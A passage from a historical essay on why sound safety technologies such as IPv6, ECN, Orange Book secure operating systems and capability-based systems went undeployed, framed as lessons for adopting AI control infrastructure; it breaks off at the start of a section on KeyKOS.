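# Why technically sound safety infrastructure often goes unused: historical cases and their lessons for AI control

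## What it means for a sound safety technology to fail

Safety infrastructure is shared equipment, software, protocols or procedures meant to prevent or limit harm rather than do the user's main task. Examples include train brakes, seat belts, encrypted email and the parts of an operating system that keep one program from accessing another's data. Some of these technologies became universal, while others met their specifications, passed their tests and then went almost unused for decades. Often the people who had to buy, install or operate a technology did not experience the problem it solved, though there are other possible reasons.

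AI control infrastructure is a recent safety technology. It consists of systems outside an AI model that limit, record, check or stop what the model does: sandboxes (closed environments in which a program can do little damage), permission systems, identities for AI agents, logs and shutdown mechanisms. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) points out that writers on AI often leave "control" and "oversight" undefined; here, control includes recording and checking as well as stopping. Builders of control infrastructure study older safety technologies because they too offer protection whose benefit is an accident that does not happen, and the companies they offer it to mainly want an AI system to get work done. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, Baker looks for lessons in the 1960s, when several people first shared one computer and defence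 and intelligence customers began to ask how to keep classified data from ordinary users.

Engineering quality is a poor guide to which technologies spread. Inter-domain multicast sends one stream to many receivers across different companies' networks. The sender emits a single copy, and routers duplicate it only where the paths to the receivers split. It was efficient in many respects, though it made routers keep track of each connection. Its code and specification were open and no legal restriction prevented its use, but network operators mostly did not deploy it. Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), an early encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, spread widely even though it misused its cipher and failed to stop attackers.

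*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) includes both cases. It is a memo from the Internet Architecture Board, which gives the internet's engineers long-range technical direction, and is number 5218 in the Request for Comments (RFC) series, where the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards. The memo is about protocols, the agreed rules by which computers exchange data. Most protocols have nothing to do with safety, but the memo is still the clearest statement available of what it means for a working technology to fail.

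### Implementation, deployment and use

Thaler and Aboba consider a protocol successful when it meets its original goals and many networks run it. They distinguish three stages on the way to success. Implementation means that working products exist, deployment means that someone has installed them and switched the feature on, and use means that people or programs rely on it. Their criteria for failure are no mainstream implementations, no deployment and no use. Equipment that supports a protocol but runs with it turned off counts as a failure of deployment. *A Framework for Measuring the Deployment of Internet Protocols* adopts Levä and Suomi's finer division into implementation, commercialization, acquisition and adoption, which includes selling and buying the product as separate steps.

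Thaler and Aboba argue that a protocol stalls because of what each party stands to gain or lose, and that missing products, installations or users are only symptoms. They therefore reject the chicken-and-egg explanation engineers often give, that nobody builds for a protocol because nobody uses it, and nobody uses it because nobody builds for it.

The stages matter because a technology can succeed at one and fail at the next. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets a router signal congestion by marking a packet, so that lost packets are no longer the only sign of it. The IETF standardised it in 2001. Early deployments crashed some home routers, and firewalls began stripping the marks or dropping the packets. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, writes that deployment across the internet "had failed". Then Linux and Windows servers began to accept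 ECN by default whenever a client asked for it, which carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 30 percent in 2012 and 65 percent in late 2014. But most of this deployed support was still far from being used, because client software did not yet ask for ECN by default. The makers of the main operating systems were still working on that when Thaler wrote.

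ECN also shows why Thaler and Aboba attach a warning to their criteria. Every protocol meets all three criteria for failure on the day it is published, so nobody can call it a failure until enough time has passed, which they put at 5 to 10 years for an average protocol. Even ten years can be too short. The IETF published IPv6 in December 1995 because the internet's original addressing scheme, IPv4, would run out of addresses. *Network Technology Adoption Why It Is Hard* (Guérin, 2018) dates IPv6's stagnation from 1995 to 2009, so an observer applying the ten-year rule in 2005 would have called it a failure. By April 2026, around half of Google's users were reaching its services over IPv6 (Michaelson, 2026, *Google hits 50% IPv6*).

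The main change in between was that the need for IPv6 grew. Content providers and internet service providers had little reason to switch while IPv4 worked well enough for them. Thaler reports that tax incentives in South Korea and Japan, and mandates in Belgium and Singapore, were mostly not valuable enough to drive significant deployment. Growth picked up only some years after regional registries had exhausted their IPv4 addresses. A judgment that a technology has failed should therefore specify a date. It is also a mistake to let advocates keep asking for ten more years, because then they never have to concede failure.

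### What successful protocols had in common

Thaler and Aboba list seven factors behind initial success, and their conclusions weight the top of the list most heavily:

1. Positive net value: the protocol meets a real need, and its benefits exceed its costs.
2. Incremental deployability: an early adopter gains something even if nobody else adopts.
3. Open code: anyone can obtain a working implementation.
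4. Freedom from usage restrictions, such as patents and fees.
5. An open specification.
6. An open process for maintaining it.
7. Good technical design.

The first two matter most. Openness becomes important when rival proposals offer similar value and are equally easy to deploy. The paper uses this to explain why IPv4 beat Novell's IPX, which it considers arguably the better design at the outset. It ranks technical design last, with "minimal impact on initial success". The plainest example is WEP, which succeeded because it gave wireless networks some security when there was no alternative and each network could switch it on without consulting any other.

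Good design starts to matter once a protocol has spread and has to cope with new purposes, larger scale and attackers. This delay hurts safety because attackers often take an interest in vulnerabilities only after a technology has become common enough to be worth attacking. The people who choose a technology early have therefore seen little of the harm that better protection would prevent. By the time they see it, they have equipment, habits and customers that depend on the weaker choice.

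In this account, the burdens of adopting a technology go well beyond its price. Even a feature that needs only software can force a hardware upgrade, because vendors often add new functions only to later versions of their code, which may not run on older machines. A technology can also interfere with daily operations, as IPsec, which protects internet traffic, does with a traffic-inspection tool that network operators may depend on. Staff need retraining. A technology can also conflict with the adopter's business model, as multicast did. With multicast, a customer sends one stream instead of thousands and the provider's routers do the copying, so a provider that charges the customer for bandwidth earns less.

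Multicast shows the importance of a condition that Thaler and Aboba think makes success easiest, which is that those who must deploy, manage or configure something are those who gain most from it. They ask for significant positive net value at *each* organisation that has to change, which is much more demanding than a positive total. Suppose a measure costs a network operator 10 and saves the operator's customers 100. Society is 90 better off, but the operator has no reason to act unless the customers pay for the measure, leave over its absence, or get a law passed. Economists call an effect that falls on someone other than the person who decides an externality. Network address translation, which lets many devices share one internet address, avoided this problem. Whoever installed it benefited that day, without having to ask even their service provider, and it spread widely despite a vague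 specification and the trouble it caused for some applications.

### Four explanations for an unused system

A working safety system can have few users in at least four quite different situations. These call for different responses, but most unused systems look alike from outside.

There may be no demand for the technology, meaning that those who must act are unwilling to spend money or effort, or give up convenience, to use it. This can happen because the harm is rare or invisible, or because it falls on somebody else, as with the operator above. *Path Aware Networking* (Dawkins, 2021), a review of mostly undeployed techniques for letting computers learn about and react to the network path between them, sums up the prevailing attitude among operators as "If it ain't broke, don't fix it".

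A sound technology can also go unused because the people who want it cannot coordinate its adoption. Many technologies have a network effect, meaning that their value to one adopter depends on how many others have adopted them. Internet security protocols are the main case. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) draws on a cost-benefit model by Ozment and Schechter to argue that a network protocol often needs some minimum level of deployment before its benefits exceed its costs. Below that level, each party does best to wait, even if all of them would prefer that everyone adopt. One way to distinguish this from missing demand is to ask whether a holdout would want the technology if everyone else had already adopted it. If not, the obstacle was something other than coordination.

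A third possibility is that the design is sound on paper but flawed in use. Engineers do not always consider this explanation first, perhaps because it puts the fault with them. *SoK* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues, 2016) surveys how protocol designs lead operators into mistakes, and singles out protocols whose designers assumed strong attackers and aimed for perfect security. These protocols are often complex and hard to deploy, maintain and use, so security features stay switched off and systems stay exposed. Signs of this kind of failure are that people wanted the protection but gave up after trying the product, or that they chose something simpler. Many people adopted SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, even though experts at first criticised its looser approach to trust.

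The last is rational refusal, where the technology works and people understand the danger, but the protection costs more than the harm it would prevent. A wall should not cost more than what it protects, a rule that Fiebig and colleagues trace to the security textbook authors Pfleeger and Pfleeger. The comparison has to include everyone's costs and everyone's harm. If refusing makes sense only because someone else suffers the damage, the case belongs with missing demand. If it still makes sense after counting everyone, non-adoption is the right outcome, and it is a failure only from the builders' point of view.

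A wrong diagnosis can lead to a remedy that fails or does harm. Better information, liability or a mandate can supply missing demand. A shared date can solve a coordination problem, and so can a gatekeeper, such as a browser maker, that can switch a technology on for many others at once. None of these fixes a design that people cannot operate, and mandating something that costs more than it saves makes matters worse. More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. For years IPv6 offered most providers nothing they wanted, and its incompatibility with what everyone already ran also held it back. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort the analysis of other people's incentives. Early IPv6 advocates, for example, overstated its security and predicted that addresses would run out years sooner than they did, and some people concluded that the protocol itself lacked credibility.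 Each historical case therefore needs testing against all four explanations, including the one the technology's advocates will like least.

### Why failures alone cannot show the cause

Looking for what unused safety technologies have in common creates a selection problem. Even if nine out of ten of them needed many parties to act together, we couldn't infer anything about why they failed without knowing how many successful technologies needed the same. IPv4, for example, succeeded despite needing many parties to act together. Thaler and Aboba record that neither IPv4 nor its competitors could be deployed incrementally, but the network was then small enough for everyone to switch at once.

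Dawkins's review is open to this objection. Experts on each technique wrote short accounts of why it had not caught on, and the conclusion that quality "had little to do with" deployment is based on a collection with hardly any successes. Thaler and Aboba did better by including both successes and failures, and they say they included enough cases to justify their conclusions. But they chose the eight cases themselves, so the cases illustrate their theory more than they test it.

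Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues (2017), in *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption*, labeled about 250 internet standards (RFCs) as successes or failures and looked for features that separated the two. Guérin, who worked on the project, reports that about 60 percent of a random sample of 200 standards had succeeded. Standards did better if they added value to other protocols built on top of them, and worse if they faced an established rival or were incompatible with their own earlier version. Security and application standards also did worse if they needed adoption across the whole internet. An earlier and more preliminary study, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), found that compatibility was key for extensions and new versions but not for entirely new protocols.

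McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, reused the same labels and added data on authors, drafts and email discussions for the 155 standards where they could get it. Their best model ranked a deployed standard above an undeployed one about 84 percent of the time, against 62 percent for the best model using the older features alone. Standards that only the two ends of a connection had to adopt were more likely to succeed, and standards that might require changes across the entire internet were less likely to, which broadly supports Thaler and Aboba. Improving security had no statistically significant association with deployment, though Guérin found that it helped among routing and operations standards, whose adopters run the infrastructure themselves. The researchers began with 177 candidate features for only 155 standards, so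 part of the model's fit may be luck, even though they pruned the list heavily.

Even a proper comparison can only estimate a technology's odds of success. Guérin's model gave IPv6 a 1.5 percent chance of succeeding. The chance rose to 75 percent for a hypothetical version that was backward compatible, did not need the whole internet to adopt it and left other protocols unchanged. The real version has none of these advantages, yet half of Google's users now use it.

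The statistical studies also have a selection problem. They cover only proposals that passed the IETF's review, so they omit ideas that never got past the draft stage, and they provide no direct evidence about brakes or saws. Nobody has a similar labelled sample outside internet standards, so the comparison there has to pair individual cases, matching an unused technology with one that offered similar protection, required similar effort, and came into wide use.

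## High-security operating systems and the market that did not appear

The American effort to build operating systems that could protect military secrets began with customers who wanted them. Until the late 1960s, defence agencies ran classified jobs one after another in locked rooms, where guards and background checks seemed sufficient. Time-sharing then put many people's programs and data into one computer's memory at once, with the users at separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly ran an unclassified cargo and passenger service, but it occasionally had to classify missions that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to process that classified information on a mainframe that people without security clearances also used. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon had a milder version of the problem, because it wanted programmers with Secret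 clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Steven Lipner traces how the government went from these two requests to planning for a mass market that it expected to appear. Lipner took part in much of this history. He worked on the Air Force's problem at MITRE, a government-funded research centre, and later reviewed the criteria the military used to grade secure systems.

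### Two reports and the reference monitor

In 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on computer security under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The Ware Report (1970) concluded that nobody could yet build a secure system that held classified data and was open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial software would lack the necessary controls. The report was classified, so few people outside the national security agencies read it.

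According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science, thought Ware's panel had listed problems but offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second study under the consultant James Anderson. The Anderson Report (1972) estimated that the Air Force lost $100 million a year by not having secure systems, and proposed an $8 million research programme. It was also blunter than Ware's panel about existing products, reporting that "tiger teams", groups hired to attack a system, had succeeded every time they tried to get past an existing system's controls.

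The panel's technical answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the checks can switch them off.
2. The system must invoke it every time. Any program that can skip the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
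3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Ordinary operating systems were far too large to meet the third requirement. Schell proposed moving everything that mattered for security into a small core, the security kernel, which would run directly on the hardware beneath the rest of the operating system. MITRE built a demonstration kernel of about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls researchers repeating, almost as a mantra, that if the good guys wrote the kernel, an enemy could write everything else and the system would still be secure.

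Lipner finds it surprising that the Anderson Report does not discuss the commercial computer industry, which designed products for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. The report assumed that the government would finish the research and publish a specification, and that capable suppliers would then bid to build systems that met it.

### Labels and clearances

On most computers, a file's owner decides who may read it, which is called discretionary access control. Under mandatory access control, the system decides, and users cannot override it. It compares the file's label, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, with the user's clearance on the same scale. Real systems also add compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons data. Between 1972 and 1976, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE worked out the standard mathematical version,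 which has two main rules. A program may not read anything above its user's clearance, and it may not write to anything with a lower label than the data it can read.

Suppose a planner with a Secret clearance is working on Secret material. The system would treat the planner's programs as follows:

| File | Label | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|---|
| War plan | Top Secret | No | Yes |
| Flight plan | Secret | Yes | Yes |
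| Cargo schedule | Unclassified | Yes | No |

The ban on writing down is needed because the planner's software may not be trustworthy, even though the planner is trusted with a clearance. Suppose the planner runs a route calculator written by somebody else, and hidden code in it copies the flight plan into the cargo schedule, where anyone can read it. Under discretionary control the copy succeeds, because the calculator runs with the planner's permissions. The ban blocks the copy whatever the program contains, so nobody has to inspect every program for such a Trojan horse. But it also means the planner has to leave the Secret session to correct a departure time in the cargo schedule.

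Early evidence suggested that people would find such rules hard to work with. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the late 1960s, gave each new file the highest classification of any file its author had opened during the session, and restricted it to people with access to all of those files. Schaefer, who worked on the system, writes that Pentagon users were confused and frustrated when they closed a file and found that it could no longer be opened. The list of people allowed to use a file often shrank to one person.

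### How a forecast replaced the customers

Schell's most ambitious project was Guardian, an attempt to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully funded the project, and it collapsed in 1976.

Researchers had trouble getting money because the military had no "validated requirement" for what they wanted to build. According to Schaefer, they tried to create demand themselves, partly by breaking into systems. His employer, the System Development Corporation, sold such attacks as a service, hoping that shocked clients would pay for a thorough redesign. The attacks succeeded, but the clients did not pay for redesigns. Some told themselves that nobody would really do such a thing. Others wanted a quick patch, which usually introduced new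 holes. Fixing a vendor's operating system properly cost more than any one client could afford, and vendors saw little demand for it across their customers.

In the late 1970s Steve Walker, who managed computer security research for the Pentagon, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, grade commercial products against them free of charge, and let government buyers choose from a list. It would stop commissioning its own secure systems, which were expensive to maintain and went out of date. The Computer Security Center opened at the National Security Agency in 1981 with Schell as deputy director, and Schaefer joined as chief scientist the next year. In August 1983 the Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover.

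Its classes ran from D to A1, and each included the requirements of the one below. The first public draft, from 1982, named systems that the authors thought would fit:

| Class | Main requirement | Candidate in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: the product failed every higher class | None |
| C1 | Users control access to their own files | Unix |
| C2 | The system holds individuals accountable and logs security events | Security add-ons for IBM's MVS |
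| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything users can reach, with attention to hidden leaks | Multics |
| B3 | A full reference monitor, kept separate from other code | The Multics of Project Guardian |
| A1 | A formal specification and a mathematically verified design | SCOMP, KVM and KSOS |

Classes B2 and above correspond roughly to high assurance, which means strong evidence, often including proof, that a system meets its security requirements. The candidate system for B3 was unfinished.

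The Orange Book defined a series of security classes that vendors were meant to work up through. They would have their existing products graded at C2, add labels to reach B1, nicknamed "training wheels", and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military had wanted all along. The plan assumed that buyers would pay for each step and that commercial companies would want mandatory controls too. Schell successfully argued for a short, strict ranking instead of a menu of separate features, because procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot be expected to compare security designs.

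The expected market also affected the technical rules. Early drafts did not require B1 systems to enforce the ban on writing data to a lower security level. The final version did, because its drafters assumed that labels would soon be everywhere and wanted application developers to handle them in only one way. This made B1, the first level above C2, harder to reach, and few developers went on to write applications that used the labels.

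### Few vendors climbed

Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluation at B2 or above. SCOMP was a secure minicomputer system that Honeywell had begun as part of Guardian. Three products had reached B1, and vendors had completed twelve evaluations at C2, some for successive versions of one product. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to Walker's new consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

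Lipner attributes the shortage of high-level products mostly to limited demand, from the government as well as everyone else. Commercial customers did not require mandatory controls and would not use them. The criteria were designed for the military problem of stopping secrets from reaching people with lower clearances. Most companies had no comparable hierarchy of clearances, and Schaefer notes that banks worried far more about someone altering a transaction than reading it.

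Government buyers behaved in unexpected ways. A procurement officer refused to let the Air Force specify a B2 operating system, on the grounds that only Multics qualified and the requirement was therefore anticompetitive. Other offices asked for A1 systems when every user already held nearly all the necessary clearances and B1 would have been enough. At least one demanded class A2, which had been dropped from the criteria because the required proofs were beyond the state of the art. Although buyers were willing to write high security into contracts, Schaefer could not persuade the Center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the Center's list of approved systems.

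The evaluations themselves also drove vendors away. Even the people who wrote the criteria disagreed about what the wording meant, so evaluators built up a body of rulings, like case law. A single ruling could take anywhere from weeks to years. Rulings tended to add requirements, and vendors had to decide on a design before they knew which ones would apply. Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor cancelled the product. Results could be surprising even at the lowest ratings. IBM's add-on RACF received only a C1 in 1984, although the draft criteria had named it as a model for C2. Lipner remembers the missing feature as a guarantee that new files would not contain leftovers from deleted ones, whereas Schaefer remembers it as audit logging that customers could not turn off. In both accounts, IBM was unwilling to add the feature because it would slow the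 system down.

The Center then focused on the lower classes under the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner's figures show 20 evaluations of all classes from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, including 17 in 1994, though repeat evaluations inflate the totals. Most vendors had their standard operating systems graded, so it became hard for an agency to buy one that had not been through a C2 evaluation. The mandate worked because its requirements were close to what vendors already sold.

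A few existing systems in the upper classes went through further evaluations in the 1990s, but Lipner records no new projects aimed at B2 or above. The slogan was probably not the only cause, since demand for the upper classes was already weak and the Center changed course partly in response to that.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading maker of minicomputers, came closest to turning the Anderson panel's idea into a mainstream product. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes the system. Its engineers wanted it to meet every A1 requirement, run on standard VAX computers with changes only to the microcode (the low-level instructions that define how a processor behaves), run existing applications, perform acceptably and meet the standards of a commercial product.

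The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine had its own security label and ran a complete copy of VMS or ULTRIX-32, both Digital operating systems. Users logged in to a trusted part of the kernel and asked to connect to a particular virtual machine. The kernel allowed the connection only if their clearance and permissions were sufficient. An attacker who took over the operating system inside one virtual machine could not endanger the kernel, and could at worst damage other virtual machines that shared its disks.

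Digital chose this design largely to save money. Around 1980 it had considered a conventional security kernel with a layer on top that imitated VMS. Building that layer would have cost about as much as building VMS, and Digital would have had to update it for every new version of VMS. This was too expensive for what Karger and colleagues call the "limited market" for A1 systems. The product could not have replaced ordinary VMS either, because it would have been slower and probably subject to export controls. By this account, Digital expected a much smaller market than the Center did and looked for a design that such a market could support.

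The VAX was difficult to divide into virtual machines. Some of its instructions revealed or changed the processor's privileged state without alerting the monitor, so Digital altered the microcode to make them hand control to the monitor. VMS also used all four of the processor's privilege levels, but the monitor needed the highest for itself. The engineers combined the two highest levels of each virtual machine into one real level and hid the change from the software inside. This gave VMS less protection against its own bugs but did not weaken its security, because programs at the second level could already promote themselves to the first.

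Digital built the kernel in layers so that reviewers could verify it from the bottom up. In a strictly layered design, each part depends only on the parts below it, so a reviewer can establish that one layer works before moving to the next. The team wrote a formal specification in the Ina Jo language and was working on proofs about it when the paper appeared. A1 required proofs about the design, but checking that the code matched the design still relied on testing and review. To prevent anyone from planting a back door, the team kept its development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from Digital's internal network.

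All this meant fewer features. The kernel did not run on three of the newer VAX models, and one virtual machine always had to run VMS to carry out management tasks. Each network line could carry data of only one class. The kernel treated each virtual disk as one object with one label, so it could not protect a Secret file and an Unclassified file separately if they sat on the same disk. The engineers also left out conveniences that would have complicated the kernel, such as debugging one virtual machine from another. Speed seems to have been tolerable. On a typical day about 40 engineers and managers edited, compiled and formatted documents on a single VAX 8800 running the kernel, and the team did all its development that way.

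The kernel was in the design phase of its A1 evaluation when the paper came out. Digital cancelled it the same year for lack of a market, and its evaluation was the last high-security one by a major vendor. The engineering was still respected two decades later, when *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) examined what it could teach about layering, keeping a kernel small and verifying it, and why the project was cancelled.

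### Were the systems sound?

The high-assurance kernels were strong against the attacks they were designed for, but there is good evidence that their security model did not suit much of the work people wanted to do. The lack of a market therefore cannot be blamed only on indifferent buyers, as advocates of high assurance might prefer.

The most damaging evidence came from email. In the Military Message Experiment of the late 1970s and early 1980s, the military tried out a message system on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. Its interface simulated the behaviour of a multilevel secure system, according to *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* by Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean. Because the security was only simulated, the experiment tested whether people could work under the rules, not whether a kernel could resist attack. Lipner summarises the result as "almost unusable" and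 hard to use securely. The rules suited email poorly because an inbox contains messages at several levels, and a program that has just displayed a Secret message may not write an Unclassified reply. The Naval Research Laboratory responded by writing security rules for the application itself, in terms of messages and what users do with them.

Designers could make the general rules workable by allowing exceptions. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of the program that sends documents to printers. Because it has to read Top Secret files, the ban on writing to lower classification levels would prevent it from putting an Unclassified document in the queue for an ordinary printer. So designers declared it a "trusted" program and exempted it. Backup software and network interfaces needed the same treatment. Somebody had to verify the code for each exemption separately, and critics argued that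 a model with so many exceptions no longer guaranteed much. Lipner says the exceptions made the mathematics unsound, but the systems were unusable without them.

Information could also leak through covert channels without any program or user breaking the rules on reading and writing. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared user can both open the same Unclassified file, and the system locks the file against changes while anyone is reading it. The program can encode information in the pattern in which it opens and closes the file, and the user can read that pattern by noting which attempts to write fail. Designers could slow such channels or log their use, but they could not eliminate them all from a practical system.

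Formal verification was also less advanced than the early talk of "penetration-proof" kernels suggested. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a Unix kernel before the work stopped. AUTODIN II, a military network whose contract called for a verified kernel, ran two and a half years late and went through a court fight over what "formal specification" meant. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1982 and chose a more conventional design that relied on encryption.

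Mandatory controls reportedly worked well at the Pentagon's data centre, where Secret-cleared programmers wrote models for Top Secret data. Information there moved mostly in one direction, between two groups whose roles rarely changed. Trouble came when the Orange Book generalised from cases like this to computing as a whole.

### The dispute over what went wrong

Lipner concludes that if the programme aimed to produce a rich supply of high-assurance systems, it failed. By 2014, the only one of those systems still on sale was a descendant of SCOMP. He thinks the Orange Book led researchers into dead ends, including mandatory security, and did more harm than good. His judgment is more credible than an outsider's might be because he helped build what he criticises, though he also has the benefit of hindsight.

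The case for partial success rests on the lower ratings. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and individual file permissions and the other C2 features are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. One reason to think so is that the add-ons the 1982 draft named as candidates for C2 were already on sale. The ratings were also weak evidence of security. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others.

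Defenders of high assurance draw a different conclusion from the same history. Schell argued that attacking and patching a system can never show that it is secure, because a team that finds nothing may just have lacked skill or imagination. He held that only a small kernel and a model of what it must do can settle the question. Schaefer still thinks the strict ladder of ratings was right and considers the more flexible criteria that replaced it confusing and harmful. He blames the collapse largely on slow, unpredictable evaluations, and complains that the industry went on to sell bloated products that would not have earned a C2. Decades of intrusions since then support his view of the danger. But in nearly every company and household, all users have the same clearance, and Schaefer concedes that the A1 controls on information flow do nothing among such users. He also concedes that a system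 of this kind could still be infected by a virus that arrives by email.

Coordination explains little of the weak demand for secure computers, because an agency that bought one was better protected whether or not other agencies did the same, although more buyers would have spread the development cost. Rational refusal explains more, since an agency could do without a secure computer by clearing every user of a machine for all the data on it, or by buying a separate machine for each classification level. The second option became cheaper every year. The Anderson panel had predicted that mainframes would become practically free, but it expected the need to share data to sustain demand for secure systems.

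Schaefer's explanation may fit some products, which faster evaluations might have saved. But faster evaluations would not have been enough to save IBM's Xenix, which passed evaluation at B2 twice under a new owner and still disappeared.

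## Capability-based systems and the cost of leaving existing software

Capability-based systems address a more common problem than high-assurance kernels, which suited organisations that ranked people by clearance. Most programs run with far more access than their task requires, so anyone who can influence a program may be able to misuse that access. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource, such as a file, and grants the right to use it. On a capability-based system, a program can reach only the resources it holds capabilities for. Engineers have built such systems since the 1960s, and at least one ran commercial work for years. Yet nearly everyone still uses operating systems that decide what a program may do mainly by checking whose account it runs under.

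### The confused deputy

The standard illustration comes from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler recorded which language features customers used and wrote this to a file called STAT in its own directory. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held BILL, the company's billing records.

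Customers could ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One customer named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for the file's directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records, which the compiler had the right to change but the customer did not.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acts for two parties and cannot indicate whose authority it is using. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but the operating system accepted either authority for any request.

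Hardy explains why the obvious repairs were inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A check for the name BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them out, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

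A stricter access list, which records who may use each file, does not solve the problem either. If the list for STAT includes the compiler and the list for BILL leaves it out, the billing records are safe, but a customer can still name STAT as the file for debugging output and destroy the statistics. The compiler must be able to write to STAT, and the operating system cannot distinguish a genuine update from a customer's debugging output.

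With capabilities, whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for STAT. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The compiler uses its own capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. The customer has no capability for STAT or BILL, and so cannot direct the debugging output to either file.

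| Where the customer tries to send debugging output | Licence for the whole directory | Access list allowing the compiler to write only STAT | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own file | Works | Works, using the customer's permission | Works |
| STAT | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| BILL | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack fails |

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses a simpler version of the story in which the compiler writes the bills itself, so it must keep its access to BILL. Capabilities still block the attack, because the compiler uses its capability for BILL only when it is billing. The paper uses the term "ambient authority" for power that a program exercises without selecting it. A Unix program, for example, requests a file by name without presenting credentials. Even without ambient authority, a badly written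 program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds until one works.

### Sharing access and taking it back

Capabilities also let one program give another a small part of its access. Suppose a text editor uses a separate spelling checker. On an ordinary system, the checker can usually read and change every file its user can, but on a capability system, the editor passes it a capability for just one document. To do this, the editor must hold capabilities for both the document and the checker, because a program can send messages only through capabilities it holds. An administrator can therefore isolate a group of programs by ensuring that no capability connects them to anything outside the group.

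The editor can also pass on less than it has, such as the right to read the document but not change it. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes a system in which different capabilities for the same object carry different rights. A read-only capability for a folder would not protect the documents inside if its holder could use it to get capabilities to change them. KeyKOS, which Hardy and others built at Tymshare, had a "sense" capability to prevent this. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, explains that anything a program fetched through the sense capability came out in its weakest form.

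To be able to withdraw access later, the editor first creates a forwarder, a small object that passes messages on to the document, and gives the checker a capability for the forwarder. When the checking is finished, the editor switches the forwarder off. The checker still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the document, and neither can any program the checker has shared it with. David Redell described this method in 1974.

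Many security researchers believed that capability systems could neither confine access nor revoke it. In an influential 1984 paper, Earl Boebert argued that such systems could not enforce the military ban on copying information to a lower classification. Suppose Alice has a low clearance and Bob a high one. Alice may write to an Unclassified file, and Bob may only read it. Alice stores her capability to write to the file inside the file itself. Bob reads the capability and can then copy secrets into the file, where Alice can see them.

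Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works if the system cannot tell capabilities from ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems can, because their kernels control the two separately. Bob can then have permission to read the file's data but not to take capabilities out of it, so the attack fails. Paul Karger, who later worked on Digital's VAX security kernel, wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, though he acknowledged there that KeyKOS had solved it.

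Capability systems make it easier than access-list systems do to give a program, such as a spelling checker, less power than the person using it. Many people also believed that the choice between the two made no difference, because both can describe the same table of who may use what, with access lists as the columns and capabilities as the rows. But the table is only a snapshot and does not specify how rights change. In practice, access-list systems give rights to user accounts, which change slowly, while capability systems give them to each running program.

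Miller and colleagues argue the technical points convincingly and show that researchers cited the supposed flaws as reasons to avoid capabilities. They offer no evidence that the same beliefs discouraged buyers, who may never have read the papers.

### KeyKOS from Tymshare to Key Logic

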